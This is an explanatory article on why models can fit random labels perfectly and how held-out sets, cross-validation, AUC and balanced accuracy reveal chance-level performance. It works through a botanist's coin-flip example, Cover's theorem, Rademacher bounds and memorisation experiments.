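# How held-out error and cross-validation expose patterns found in random labels, and when they fail

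## Training error, true error and random labels

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of an item and returns a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, or oak or beech for a leaf. In machine learning, an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the known labels of a collection of examples. The rule is only useful if it also works on items outside the collection. Often it doesn't, because the algorithm has overfitted, meaning it has fitted patterns that occur in the collection only by chance.

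One way to study overfitting is to train an algorithm on random labels. If a coin flip decides each label, any pattern the algorithm finds between items and labels is an accident. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that neural networks can still fit such labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence of learning. That evidence has to come from items the algorithm did not see, and researchers can collect it with held-out data, cross-validation and predicted probabilities. These checks work well under certain conditions, which are easy to violate.

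### A hundred leaves and a coin

Suppose a botanist picks 100 leaves, ten from each of ten trees, and measures each leaf's length, width, colour and edge. These measurements are the input, x. The botanist then flips a coin for each leaf and records the result as the label, y, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A classifier f takes a leaf's measurements and outputs 0 or 1.

The training error of f is the share of mistakes it makes on the leaves used to fit it. The true error is the share it would make, in the long run, on new leaves from the same source. "Source" means the whole process that produces a labelled item: here, picking another leaf in the same wood and flipping the coin again. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, write the two quantities as an average over the sample and an expectation over the source:

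training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n items in the sample

true error = E[loss(f(X), Y)], for a new item (X, Y) from the source

The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The same two formulas also work with other losses, such as the squared difference between a predicted number and the real one.

Anyone with the data can compute a classifier's training error, but we normally can't compute its true error, because nobody has the whole source the data came from. Coin-flip labels are an exception. Whatever a new leaf's measurements, its label is heads with probability one half, so either prediction has a one-half chance of being wrong. Every classifier therefore has a true error of exactly one half.

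### Two meanings of "generalisation error"

"Generalization error" has two meanings in the literature. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use it as a synonym for the true error, and the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) also defines it as the expected loss. Zhang and colleagues use it for the difference between training error and test error, and *The Method of Gaps* (2024) describes a definition of this second kind as common. Hardt and Recht call the difference the generalization gap, but note that some people also call it generalization error.

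From here on, "true error" means the expected share of mistakes on new items, and "generalisation gap" means true error minus training error.

*Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) points out that the true error and the gap between true and training error are equal when the training error is zero, which hides the ambiguity in experiments on random labels. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. For example, the classifier that answers 1 for every leaf makes about 50 mistakes on the sample and has a true error of one half, so its gap is close to zero even though it does no better than guessing. A small gap only means that the training error is close to the true error, which may be high.

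### Why training error comes out too low

If the botanist writes down a classifier before flipping the coin, it has an even chance of being wrong on each leaf. The number of mistakes on 100 leaves averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the training error may be a bit high or low, but on average it equals the true error of 50%. *Understanding Machine Learning* includes the general result as an exercise: for a classifier fixed in advance, the expected training error equals the true error.

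If the botanist writes down ten classifiers, each with arbitrary answers, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the 100 leaves, that classifier will make about 42 mistakes on average. Its true error is still one half, because every classifier's true error is one half.

| Classifiers to choose from | Average mistakes of the best one on the 100 leaves | Its true error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% |
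| 2 | 47 | 50% |
| 10 | 42 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 34 | 50% |
| every possible set of answers (2¹⁰⁰) | 0 | 50% |

The downward bias comes entirely from the choosing. For any procedure that picks the classifier with the lowest training error from a fixed list, a short chain of inequalities proves that the bias can't go the other way:

E[training error of the chosen classifier] ≤ lowest true error on the list ≤ E[true error of the chosen classifier]

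The first step holds because the chosen classifier's training error is no higher than that of any other classifier on the list. This includes the classifier with the lowest true error, whose training error equals its true error on average. The second step holds because the chosen classifier is itself on the list, so its true error can't be below the lowest true error there.

The last row of the table describes a lookup table, which requires no search. It stores the 100 inputs with their labels, returns the stored label for any stored input, and returns 0 for anything else. Its training error is 0 as long as no two leaves have the same measurements, and its true error is one half. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses a similar memoriser to show that a model can reach the minimum average loss on a sample and still be useless.

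Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also describe a lookup table, which predicts from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. It too has a training error of 0 and a true error of one half, but its labels are not random. The tasty papayas fill a square region that covers half of the possible inputs, and a classifier restricted to simple shapes could learn it. The two errors show that the lookup table learned nothing useful, but they do not show whether there was anything to learn. The lookup table is also less artificial than it looks, because Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a polynomial with a threshold can reproduce it exactly.

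Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, traces the problem to a violated independence assumption. We usually trust an average because of the law of large numbers, which in its standard form needs independent draws of the same quantity. The losses on the 100 leaves are such draws if the classifier is fixed in advance, but the lookup table was built from the 100 labels. If leaf 17 had come up tails instead of heads, its entry in the table would have changed too, and the loss there would still be 0. Schmidt restores independence by fixing the classifier first and then scoring it on separate data.

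Hardt and Recht show that if a classifier fixed in advance has a true error above ε, the probability that it makes no mistakes on n items is at most e^(−εn). With 100 items and ε = 3%, that is about 1 in 20. A botanist whose classifier, fixed in advance, got all 100 leaves right could fairly conclude that its true error is probably below 3%. Applying the same formula to the lookup table would give the same conclusion, even though the table is wrong half the time. Hardt and Recht warn that the analysis does not apply once the classifier depends on the data, and in machine learning it nearly always does.

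### Three kinds of random label

"Random labels" can mean several things, and the differences matter once the data are split into parts.

With **independent flips**, the botanist flips the coin once for each leaf, as above. The number of heads varies from one run to the next (between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time), and one leaf's label gives no information about another's. This is the easiest case to reason about. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) shows that, for any number of equally likely labels, memorising the training labels does not help predict independently drawn test labels, and no predictor does better on average than one that gives every label the same probability.

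Suppose the leaves have real labels, 50 oak and 50 beech. The botanist writes the labels on cards, shuffles them and deals one to each leaf. Shuffling is a popular control because it breaks the link between leaf and label but keeps the counts. It also makes the labels slightly dependent on each other. If leaf 1 gets an oak card, only 49 of the remaining 99 cards are oak, or 49.5%. That half-point drop from 50% is enough to push some cross-validated scores below chance.

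It also matters whether labels are shuffled before or after the data is split into training and held-out sets. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) uses shuffled labels to check its probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal states of an image-generating model. It shuffles the training and held-out labels separately, so each set keeps its class balance and the shuffled labels in one set don't depend on those in the other.

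Shuffling also preserves any imbalance in the real labels. With 90 oaks and 10 beeches, a classifier that always answers "oak" is right 90% of the time on shuffled labels. A class's base rate is the share of examples that belong to it. The chance level is the expected score of a classifier whose inputs contain no information about the labels. For accuracy with two classes, the chance level is one half only when the classes are equally common, because otherwise a classifier can beat one half by favouring the more common class.

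Suppose a botanist collects ten leaves from each of ten trees and flips a coin once per tree to label all its leaves. These 100 group labels come from only ten coin flips. If leaves from one tree resemble each other, a classifier can learn to recognise the tree and correctly label a new leaf from it, but it would still do no better than chance on an eleventh tree. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) assigns labels in this way to whole "buckets" of samples, and shuffles them between buckets. Whether group labels are learnable depends on what counts as a new item, so the definition of true error has to state the "source" precisely.

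Labels can look random and still carry information about the true classes. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small neural network on images of handwritten digits after replacing every label, then scored it against the true digits. The network got 10.1% right, which is chance, both with labels drawn evenly from all ten digits and with shuffled labels. When they instead drew each label at random from the nine wrong digits, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The network could only avoid the right answer that reliably if it had learned something about it, and it could learn this because each label ruled out one wrong digit. Baygorrea and Gomes caution that studies using such labels in place of random ones may be studying a learnable task.

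### Held-out sets, cross-validation and AUC

A held-out set is a part of the data, say 30 of the 100 leaves, that the botanist keeps out of the fitting and uses only to count the finished classifier's mistakes. Those 30 labels played no part in choosing the classifier, so the fraction it gets wrong equals its true error on average, as it did for the classifier written down before the coin flips.

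Cross-validation splits the data into folds, say five folds of 20 leaves, and scores each fold with a classifier fitted to the other four, so every leaf is used once for testing. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends it over a single held-out set because one split may be favourable or unfavourable by chance.

Both methods can measure accuracy or error, but many studies instead report AUC ("area under the curve", named after a graph from which it can be computed). AUC applies to classifiers that give each item a score, such as an estimated probability of heads. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. On a sample, it is computed by comparing every positive with every negative. If three heads leaves score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two tails leaves score 0.7 and 0.3, the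 heads leaf scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The chance level for AUC, unlike that for accuracy, doesn't depend on the base rate. The classifier that always answers "oak" gives every leaf the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5, even when its accuracy is 90%. The lookup table has an AUC of 1 on the 100 stored leaves but 0.5 on new leaves, because it gives every new leaf the same answer.

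### Spurious structure

The best of the ten classifiers made 42 mistakes and matched the other 58 of the 100 labels, so the sample does contain a pattern. The source does not, because there the same classifier matches only half the labels. Spurious structure is a pattern that is present in the sample but absent from the source.

Testing enough patterns will usually turn up one that fits random labels by chance. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans for a link with acne, one colour at a time, until a colour passes the usual 5% significance threshold. If the tests are independent and no colour has any effect, the probability of at least one false positive in twenty tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A botanist who tested twenty measurements of each leaf against random labels would run a similar risk, and a flexible classifier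 can combine measurements in far more than twenty ways.

Many authors also call a correlation spurious when it exists in the source but for an unwelcome reason. If the photographer shot all the oaks on sunny days, brightness is a confound that will also predict "oak" in any further photographs taken the same way. New data from the same source will therefore show this correlation again, but not a pattern that exists only in the sample.

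## Why a flexible classifier can fit random labels perfectly

The lookup table fits random labels by storing them. Most classifiers instead have adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the classifier's answers match the labels. Whether any setting of the weights can match a given set of random labels depends largely on how many weights there are compared with examples. For linear classifiers, the simplest common type, this relationship has an exact formula.

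### Counting what a hyperplane can separate

A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts heads if the total is positive and tails if it is negative. The n items are points in a space with d dimensions, one for each measurement. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane through the origin (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3), with heads on one side and tails on the other. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points, and hyperplanes may be able to produce only some of them.

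Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the number of separable labellings, which became known as Cover's theorem after his journal article of 1965:

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

Here (m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m, and is zero if k is larger than m. The formula holds for points in general position, meaning no point in any group of d or fewer is a weighted sum of the others in the group.

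*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short version of the proof, which adds one point at a time. Suppose we add a new point to n points that already have a separable labelling. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so C(n, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). A single point has two labellings, and applying this recurrence repeatedly from there gives the formula. Cover credits the idea behind this kind of proof to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

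Many linear classifiers also add a constant, called an intercept, so that the hyperplane doesn't have to pass through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains that this is equivalent to adding one dimension. A line in the plane with an intercept has three weights, so it can separate the two classes in C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's corners. It fails on the two labellings in which opposite corners match and neighbours differ.

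If n is at most d, the sum includes every term from (n−1 choose 0) to (n−1 choose n−1). These add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, and doubling gives 2ⁿ, so a hyperplane can separate every labelling. If n = 2d, the sum includes exactly the first half of the terms. The second half repeats the same values in reverse order, so a hyperplane can separate exactly half of the labellings.

The formula can also be read as a statement about coins. The share of labellings that are separable equals the probability of fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses. For 100 items, this gives:

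| Weights | Chance that a linear classifier can fit 100 coin flips |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 in 10²⁴ |
| 40 | 2% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 98% |
| 100 or more | 100% |

With four measurements per leaf and an intercept, the botanist has five weights and no realistic chance of a perfect fit. The change from almost impossible to almost certain gets sharper as the numbers of items and weights grow, and the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that it approaches a step. With 10,000 items, the chance of a perfect fit rises from 2% at 4,900 weights to 98% at 5,100.

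### A hundred prompts with 8,192 activations

Probes on language models often have far more weights than they need to fit random labels. Suppose a researcher records 8,192 activation values for each of 100 prompts, as one might with a large Llama model. A linear probe on these values has 8,192 weights, over 80 times as many as it needs to fit any labeling of the prompts.

We can also see this without Cover's theorem. If we label heads +1 and tails −1 and require the probe's total for each prompt to equal its label, we get 100 equations in 8,192 unknowns. As long as the 100 activation vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), these equations have infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are. The probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on any set of labels, so the researcher learns nothing about the labels from that score.

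The independence condition matters because real data often vary in fewer directions than the number of measurements suggests. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to such data. If all the activation vectors lay in a flat subspace of 40 dimensions, with the points otherwise in general position, the formula would use 40 instead of 8,192, and the chance of a perfect fit would drop to 2%. This drop depends on the subspace being flat, because points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many directions can be as easy to separate as points scattered through the whole space.

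A perfect fit also leaves the labels of many new points undecided. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training labels puts it on the heads side and another puts it on the tails side. The probability of ambiguity, averaged over separable labellings, is C(n, d−1)/C(n, d). When d is large, this is close to 1 until n reaches 2d, and then falls as 1/(n/d − 1). With 100 prompts, practically every new prompt is ambiguous, and even with 24,576 prompts, three times the number of weights, about half would be. Cover notes that this calculation ignores two things that help in practice: real categories tend to form clusters, and training methods tend to put the hyperplane midway between them.

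### Networks need few weights to fit anything

The botanist's linear classifier fails to fit the random labels perfectly because four measurements give it too few weights. A neural network can have any number of weights, even when there are few measurements. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct items with d measurements each. For 100 leaves with four measurements each, that is 204 weights.

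Their construction first combines each leaf's measurements into a single number, different for every leaf, and orders the leaves by that number. It then uses 100 simple units. Each unit outputs zero for numbers up to a threshold, and its output rises steadily above that. The thresholds are placed so that the first leaf activates only the first unit, the second leaf activates the first two, and so on. The weight on the first unit can be set to give the first leaf its label. The weight on the second unit then corrects the output for the second leaf without affecting the first, and the process continues to the hundredth leaf.

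This proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training would find them.

### Rademacher complexity

Statisticians have a measure of how well a collection of classifiers can fit coin flips. Code the labels σ₁, …, σₙ as +1 or −1, and do the same for a classifier's answers h(xᵢ). The product σᵢh(xᵢ) is then 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake. The Rademacher complexity of a collection H on a given set of inputs is

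R = E[ the largest value, over h in H, of (1/n) × Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

where the expectation is over the coin flips. In words, flip the coins, find the classifier in H that fits them best, take its share of right answers minus its share of mistakes, and average over many repetitions. A single classifier has R = 0. The best of ten arbitrary classifiers made about 42 mistakes on the 100 leaves, so R is roughly 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. For a collection that can fit every labelling, R = 1.

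R matters because it appears in a guarantee about the true error. In the version that Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, quote for two classes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier in H at once:

true error ≤ training error + R + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.04. If R is 0.05 and the chosen classifier has a training error of 10%, its true error is at most about 19%. If R is 1, the right-hand side is at least 1.04, so the bound is useless, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

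R depends on the inputs and on the collection of classifiers, but not on the real labels, so it is the same whether the labels follow a pattern or are coin flips. A network that fits coin flips perfectly has a generalisation gap of one half on those flips. Any bound on the gap that ignores the labels must cover this case, so it can't be below one half for real labels either.

### The 2016 experiments

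In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 held out. They trained several networks on the true labels, and then again after replacing every training label with a random one. Each image kept its random label throughout training, and they used the same training algorithm settings for both sets of labels.

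| Network | Held-out accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Held-out accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 85.75–89.31% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00–83.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 76.07–81.22% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39–53.35% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.39–50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

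The ranges cover runs with and without regularisation, which refers to techniques meant to discourage overfitting. Inception reached 100% training accuracy in every run, with true or random labels. Only the held-out accuracy differed. On random labels it was close to 10%, the chance level for ten equally common classes.

The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training image, and that size alone makes its fit to random labels less surprising. Zhang and colleagues had expected training on random labels to stall or slow down a lot, but it took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels.

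They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network, without any retuning, fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% right on held-out images, where chance is 0.1%. The network still fitted 91.18% with two forms of regularisation, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The one exception was on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels. The ImageNet network could also learn the true labels without any regularisation, though its held-out accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still about 600 times chance.

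Zhang and colleagues concluded that R must be close to 1 for many such networks. They did not compute R, and the definition above covers two classes rather than ten or a thousand. But the inference is reasonable, because R depends on the best fit that any setting of the weights can achieve, and that fit is at least as good as the one training finds.

Newer experiments give the same basic result. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, each from a different random starting point. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On held-out images, they grew increasingly confident while disagreeing with each other, much as one would expect from Cover's ambiguous points. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an LSTM, a type of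 network designed for sequences, did not fit its random labels perfectly.

Attri and Guth also varied the amount of data and the width of the network. Fitting random labels on more images required wider networks, with roughly a third more width for each doubling of the data. However, each image had to be shown fewer times as the dataset grew. The formula they fitted to their results implies about 59 passes through the data to reach 95% training accuracy with 3,125 images, but only about 36 with 50,000. If the networks worked like lookup tables, with a separate entry for each image, the number of passes should not depend on the size of the dataset. Attri and Guth do not know why it fell. The effect also appeared with images made of random pixels, so shared features of natural photographs can't be the whole explanation.

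### Partly corrupted labels

Real datasets often contain some wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by replacing each CIFAR-10 label, with probability p, by one drawn at random from the ten classes. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every value of p. Held-out error rose steadily with p and reached the chance level of 90% only as p approached 1.

Labels that are only partly randomized still carry signal. If p is 40%, about 36% of the labels are wrong, since one replacement in ten happens to pick the right class. Among the training images of frogs, about 64% still have the label "frog" and about 4% have each of the other labels. Even at p = 90%, "frog" is about twice as common as any other label, at 19% against 9%. A network can learn that "frog" is the most common label for these images and apply that to new ones. If it also reaches 100% training accuracy, it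 has reproduced every wrong label, about 18,000 of them at p = 40%.

So a network with a good held-out score may still have memorised random labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on data that included a separate group of cats and dogs with coin-flip labels. In one of the training set-ups, all five networks fitted the coin-flip group completely while their error on test images stayed close to the lowest value observed. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels also approached 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell as the corruption increased.

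Baygorrea and Gomes measured memorisation on handwritten digits by calculating how much information a network's predictions contain about the noisy labels once the true digit is known. For example, a network might answer 3 more often for a 7 wrongly labelled 3 than for other 7s. On the training images, this quantity rose as the network memorised. On held-out images with newly drawn noisy labels, it stayed near zero, as expected for independent noise. Detecting memorisation this way requires checking the training examples and knowing which labels are wrong, and people usually don't know that outside an experiment.

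### Benign interpolation

A classifier interpolates its training labels when it fits them exactly. Statisticians long treated interpolation of noisy data as a sign of overfitting, so networks that interpolate and still do well on new data were a puzzle. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the attempts to solve it.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why random labels rule out the idea that training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the huge number of classifiers a network could represent. If it did, the classical bounds would apply to that subset, and the generalisation gap would have to be small. On random labels the true error is high whatever the network does, so the training error would have to be high too. But the same training procedure brings the training error down to almost zero.

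Sterkenburg and colleagues also give an argument that applies to ordinary noisy data. Suppose a fraction q of the labels in the source are wrong in a way that no classifier can predict. Every classifier then has a true error of at least q when scored against those labels. An interpolating classifier has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least q, however large the sample. They conclude that bounds on the gap are uninformative in this case. This slightly overstates the case, since a guarantee that the gap is below 12% would still be useful if q were 10%. But the argument does rule out any guarantee that the gap shrinks to zero as the data grow, which classical theory offers for simple collections of classifiers.

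Making a network larger can even lower held-out error. In double descent, held-out error first falls as the model grows, rises as the model nears the size where it can just fit the training data, and then falls again as it grows further. Many researchers think the second fall happens because a larger model has more ways to fit the data exactly, and training tends to pick a simple one. In one version of this explanation, the fitted function has a smooth part that makes the useful predictions and a spiky part that bends sharply at individual training points to match their noisy labels. New items rarely land on a spike, so the spikes add little to held-out error.

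Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may prefer such solutions, but they argue that calling them simple doesn't explain why they predict well. They know of no theorem that connects the properties of a single classifier emphasized in newer accounts, such as small weights, to a low true error in the way the classical theorems do for the size of a collection of classifiers. Whether a classifier counts as simple also depends on how one chooses to describe it.

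An older result from Zhang and colleagues supports their doubts. They fitted the labels of handwritten digits exactly, using the interpolating solution with the smallest weights, and got a held-out error of 1.2%. When they transformed the images first, the error fell to 0.6%, but the size of the weights (their norm) rose from about 220 to 390. If small weights explained the good predictions, the error should have risen too.

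### Measuring memorisation during ordinary training

Training a network on random labels shows how much it could memorise, but not how much it does memorise when the labels are real. Becker and colleagues designed a way to measure the latter. They give every training image a second, random label and attach a small extra output layer, the random-label prediction head, which learns to predict that label. The rest of the network trains only on the real labels. The head can therefore succeed only if the features the network computes for its real task are specific enough to tell individual images apart.

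The head of ViT-B/32, an image network, got about 70% of random ImageNet labels right by the end of training when there were 100,000 possible labels. When Becker and colleagues attached a head to an untrained network, it failed, so the result depends on what the network learned as well as on the head. The exact figure needs some care because a head with more possible labels also has more weights of its own, and giving each image a unique label produced a higher score.

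They then tried to reduce memorisation by adding a penalty that trains the network to make the head fail. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and held-out accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes, the same kind of penalty left training accuracy unchanged and lowered held-out accuracy. This happened with two types of network, which suggests that the data made the difference.

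Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising individual examples helps when a class has few of them, because a new image may resemble one unusual training image even if it has little in common with the rest of its class. In line with this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset. It helped substantially when they added wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising.

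It is less clear that the gain on ImageNet came from memorising less. The penalty acted on the last of the network's twelve layers, and heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting the random labels, so some of the memorisation had moved to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all twelve layers, it suppressed memorisation throughout the network but did not improve held-out accuracy.

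## Why an untouched held-out set shows chance accuracy

Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted every random training label but classified only about 10% of the held-out images correctly, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve. A short calculation shows that any classifier would have the same held-out accuracy, provided the held-out labels are independent of everything that determines its answers.

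### The derivation

Suppose the botanist finishes fitting a classifier f, picks some new leaves, and flips a coin for each. Let X be the measurements of one new leaf and Y its label. The classifier is right if its answer and the coin are both 1 or both 0:

P(f(X) = Y) = P(f(X) = 1 and Y = 1) + P(f(X) = 0 and Y = 0)

If the coin is independent of the answer, each term on the right is a product of two probabilities:

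P(f(X) = Y) = P(f(X) = 1) × ½ + P(f(X) = 0) × ½ = ½

The classifier always answers 0 or 1, and either answer matches a random held-out label with probability one half. It is therefore correct on each held-out example with probability one half. Held-out accuracy is the average over these examples, so its expected value is also one half.

This calculation holds however the botanist built f. The bound in the previous section was useless for a network that can fit any labels because it contained the Rademacher complexity R, but this calculation has no such term. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the procedure as a game between a learner and a verifier. The only requirement on the learner is that it commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples.

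Accuracy on new coin-flip labels is at chance even if the training labels aren't random. A classifier that separates oaks from beeches perfectly will still match half of the new flips on average. The same is true when a new leaf has exactly the same measurements as a stored one, because the lookup table returns the old flip, which matches the new flip half the time.

### Where independence enters

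We can replace each joint probability with a product if the label is independent of the answer f(X). That answer depends on both the classifier and the leaf's measurements, so it is enough for the label to be independent of the two taken together.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives this explanation for why held-out estimates are valid, and warns that analysts lose the independence when they use the same held-out set to choose between classifiers. The botanist would also lose it by using all the labels to decide which measurements to keep before setting some leaves aside. In both cases, the held-out labels have influenced f.

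The label can also depend on the input, as when every oak photograph was taken in sunlight. If one coin flip sets the label for every leaf on a tree, and the classifier was trained on some of those leaves, then a new leaf's label depends on the combination of the classifier and the leaf's measurements.

The expected accuracy is one half even if the held-out leaves are not independent of each other, because expected values add up even for dependent quantities. But dependence changes how far the accuracy tends to be from one half. Suppose the held-out set has 30 leaves from three new trees, with one flip per tree, and the classifier gives the same answer for every leaf on a tree. It gets all 30 right with probability 1/8. With a separate flip for each leaf, that probability would be about one in a billion.

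### Chance level when one class is more common

Suppose 90% of the leaves are oaks, and the labels are otherwise unrelated to the measurements. If a classifier answers "oak" for a share q of the leaves, its expected accuracy is

q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.1

| How often the classifier answers "oak" | Expected accuracy | Expected balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| always | 90% | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 82% | 50% |
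| half the time | 50% | 50% |
| never | 10% | 50% |

None of these classifiers has any information about the labels, so "chance accuracy" could mean several things. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) uses 82% as its benchmark, the accuracy expected from guessing each class as often as it occurs. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* compares this with always naming the most common class, and notes that the two benchmarks give different estimates of a classifier's improvement over chance. The 90% base rate is the safer benchmark because no classifier without information about the labels can beat it on average.

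Choosing the lower reference can cause mistakes. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training leaf. On shuffled labels, it copies "oak" nine times out of ten and gets about 82% right. A more restricted classifier that learns only that oaks are common gets 90%. The restricted classifier would seem to have learned something the nearest-neighbour classifier missed, but neither can tell an oak from a beech.

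Balanced accuracy has a chance level of one half at any base rate, because it averages the share of oaks that the classifier gets right and the share of beeches it gets right. A classifier without information answers "oak" at the same rate q for both species, so it gets a share q of the oaks and 1 − q of the beeches right, and these average to one half. AUC also has a chance level of one half, because a random oak and a random beech are equally likely to have the higher score if the labels are unrelated to the scores.

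The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, construct a test set of 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that always answers "negative" is 99.0% accurate, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives and raises 495 false alarms is 94.9% accurate. Balanced accuracy puts the model ahead, with 87.5% against 50.0% for the rule. Straube and Krell (2014), in *How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events?*, find the same reversal with much milder imbalance. With four negatives for every positive, always answering "negative" is 80% accurate, while a classifier that gets 90% of positives and 70% of negatives right is 74% accurate.

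The problem also affects language models that grade other models' outputs. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes that safety evaluations often use very unbalanced test sets, on which a grader can score well by always giving the more common verdict.

Some other measures for rare classes have no fixed chance level. One is average precision, which summarises how many of the highest-scoring items are positive. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.512 when half the items are positive and 0.011 when 1% are.

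Scores still vary by chance around a fixed reference, and they vary more when one class is small. If a classifier guesses either class with equal probability on 50 oak leaves and 50 beech leaves, its balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 90 oak leaves and 10 beech leaves, that rises to 8.3 points, because half of the score depends on the ten beech leaves. For random scores without ties, the same change in class sizes raises the standard deviation of the AUC from about 0.06 to 0.10.

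### How far noise strays from one half

An expected accuracy of one half doesn't mean that every held-out set will give a score of 50%. If a classifier has a true accuracy of θ and the m held-out items are independent, the number of correct answers has a binomial distribution, the same as the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, derives the standard deviation of the error rate, which is the same for the accuracy and is also called the standard error:

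√(θ(1 − θ)/m)

For coin-flip labels and 100 items, this is 5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many items. The exact probabilities for 100 items are:

| Correct answers out of 100 | Probability when the labels are coin flips |
|---|---|
| 55 or more | 18% |
| 58 or more | 6.7% |
| 59 or more | 4.4% |
| 60 or more | 2.8% |
| 65 or more | 0.2% |
| 70 or more | 0.004% |

A classifier needs at least 59 correct answers to beat chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A classifier trained on random labels will still get 60 or more right in about one in 35 held-out sets.

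Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but looser answer. For any classifier fixed in advance and any margin t,

P(held-out accuracy ≥ θ + t) ≤ e^(−2mt²)

With 100 items and a margin of 10 points, the right-hand side is e⁻², or 13.5%, almost five times the exact 2.8%. The inequality is useful because it holds for every θ and every m, and for any score that averages independent values between 0 and 1.

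Langford compares a Hoeffding-type formula with the exact binomial calculation on a weather classifier that makes 38 mistakes on 100 days. The 90% interval for its true error is 26% to 50% with the formula and 30% to 47% with the exact calculation. The first interval barely includes 50% and the second clearly excludes it, so the looser formula could hide a real signal. Langford recommends the exact calculation, which any computer can do.

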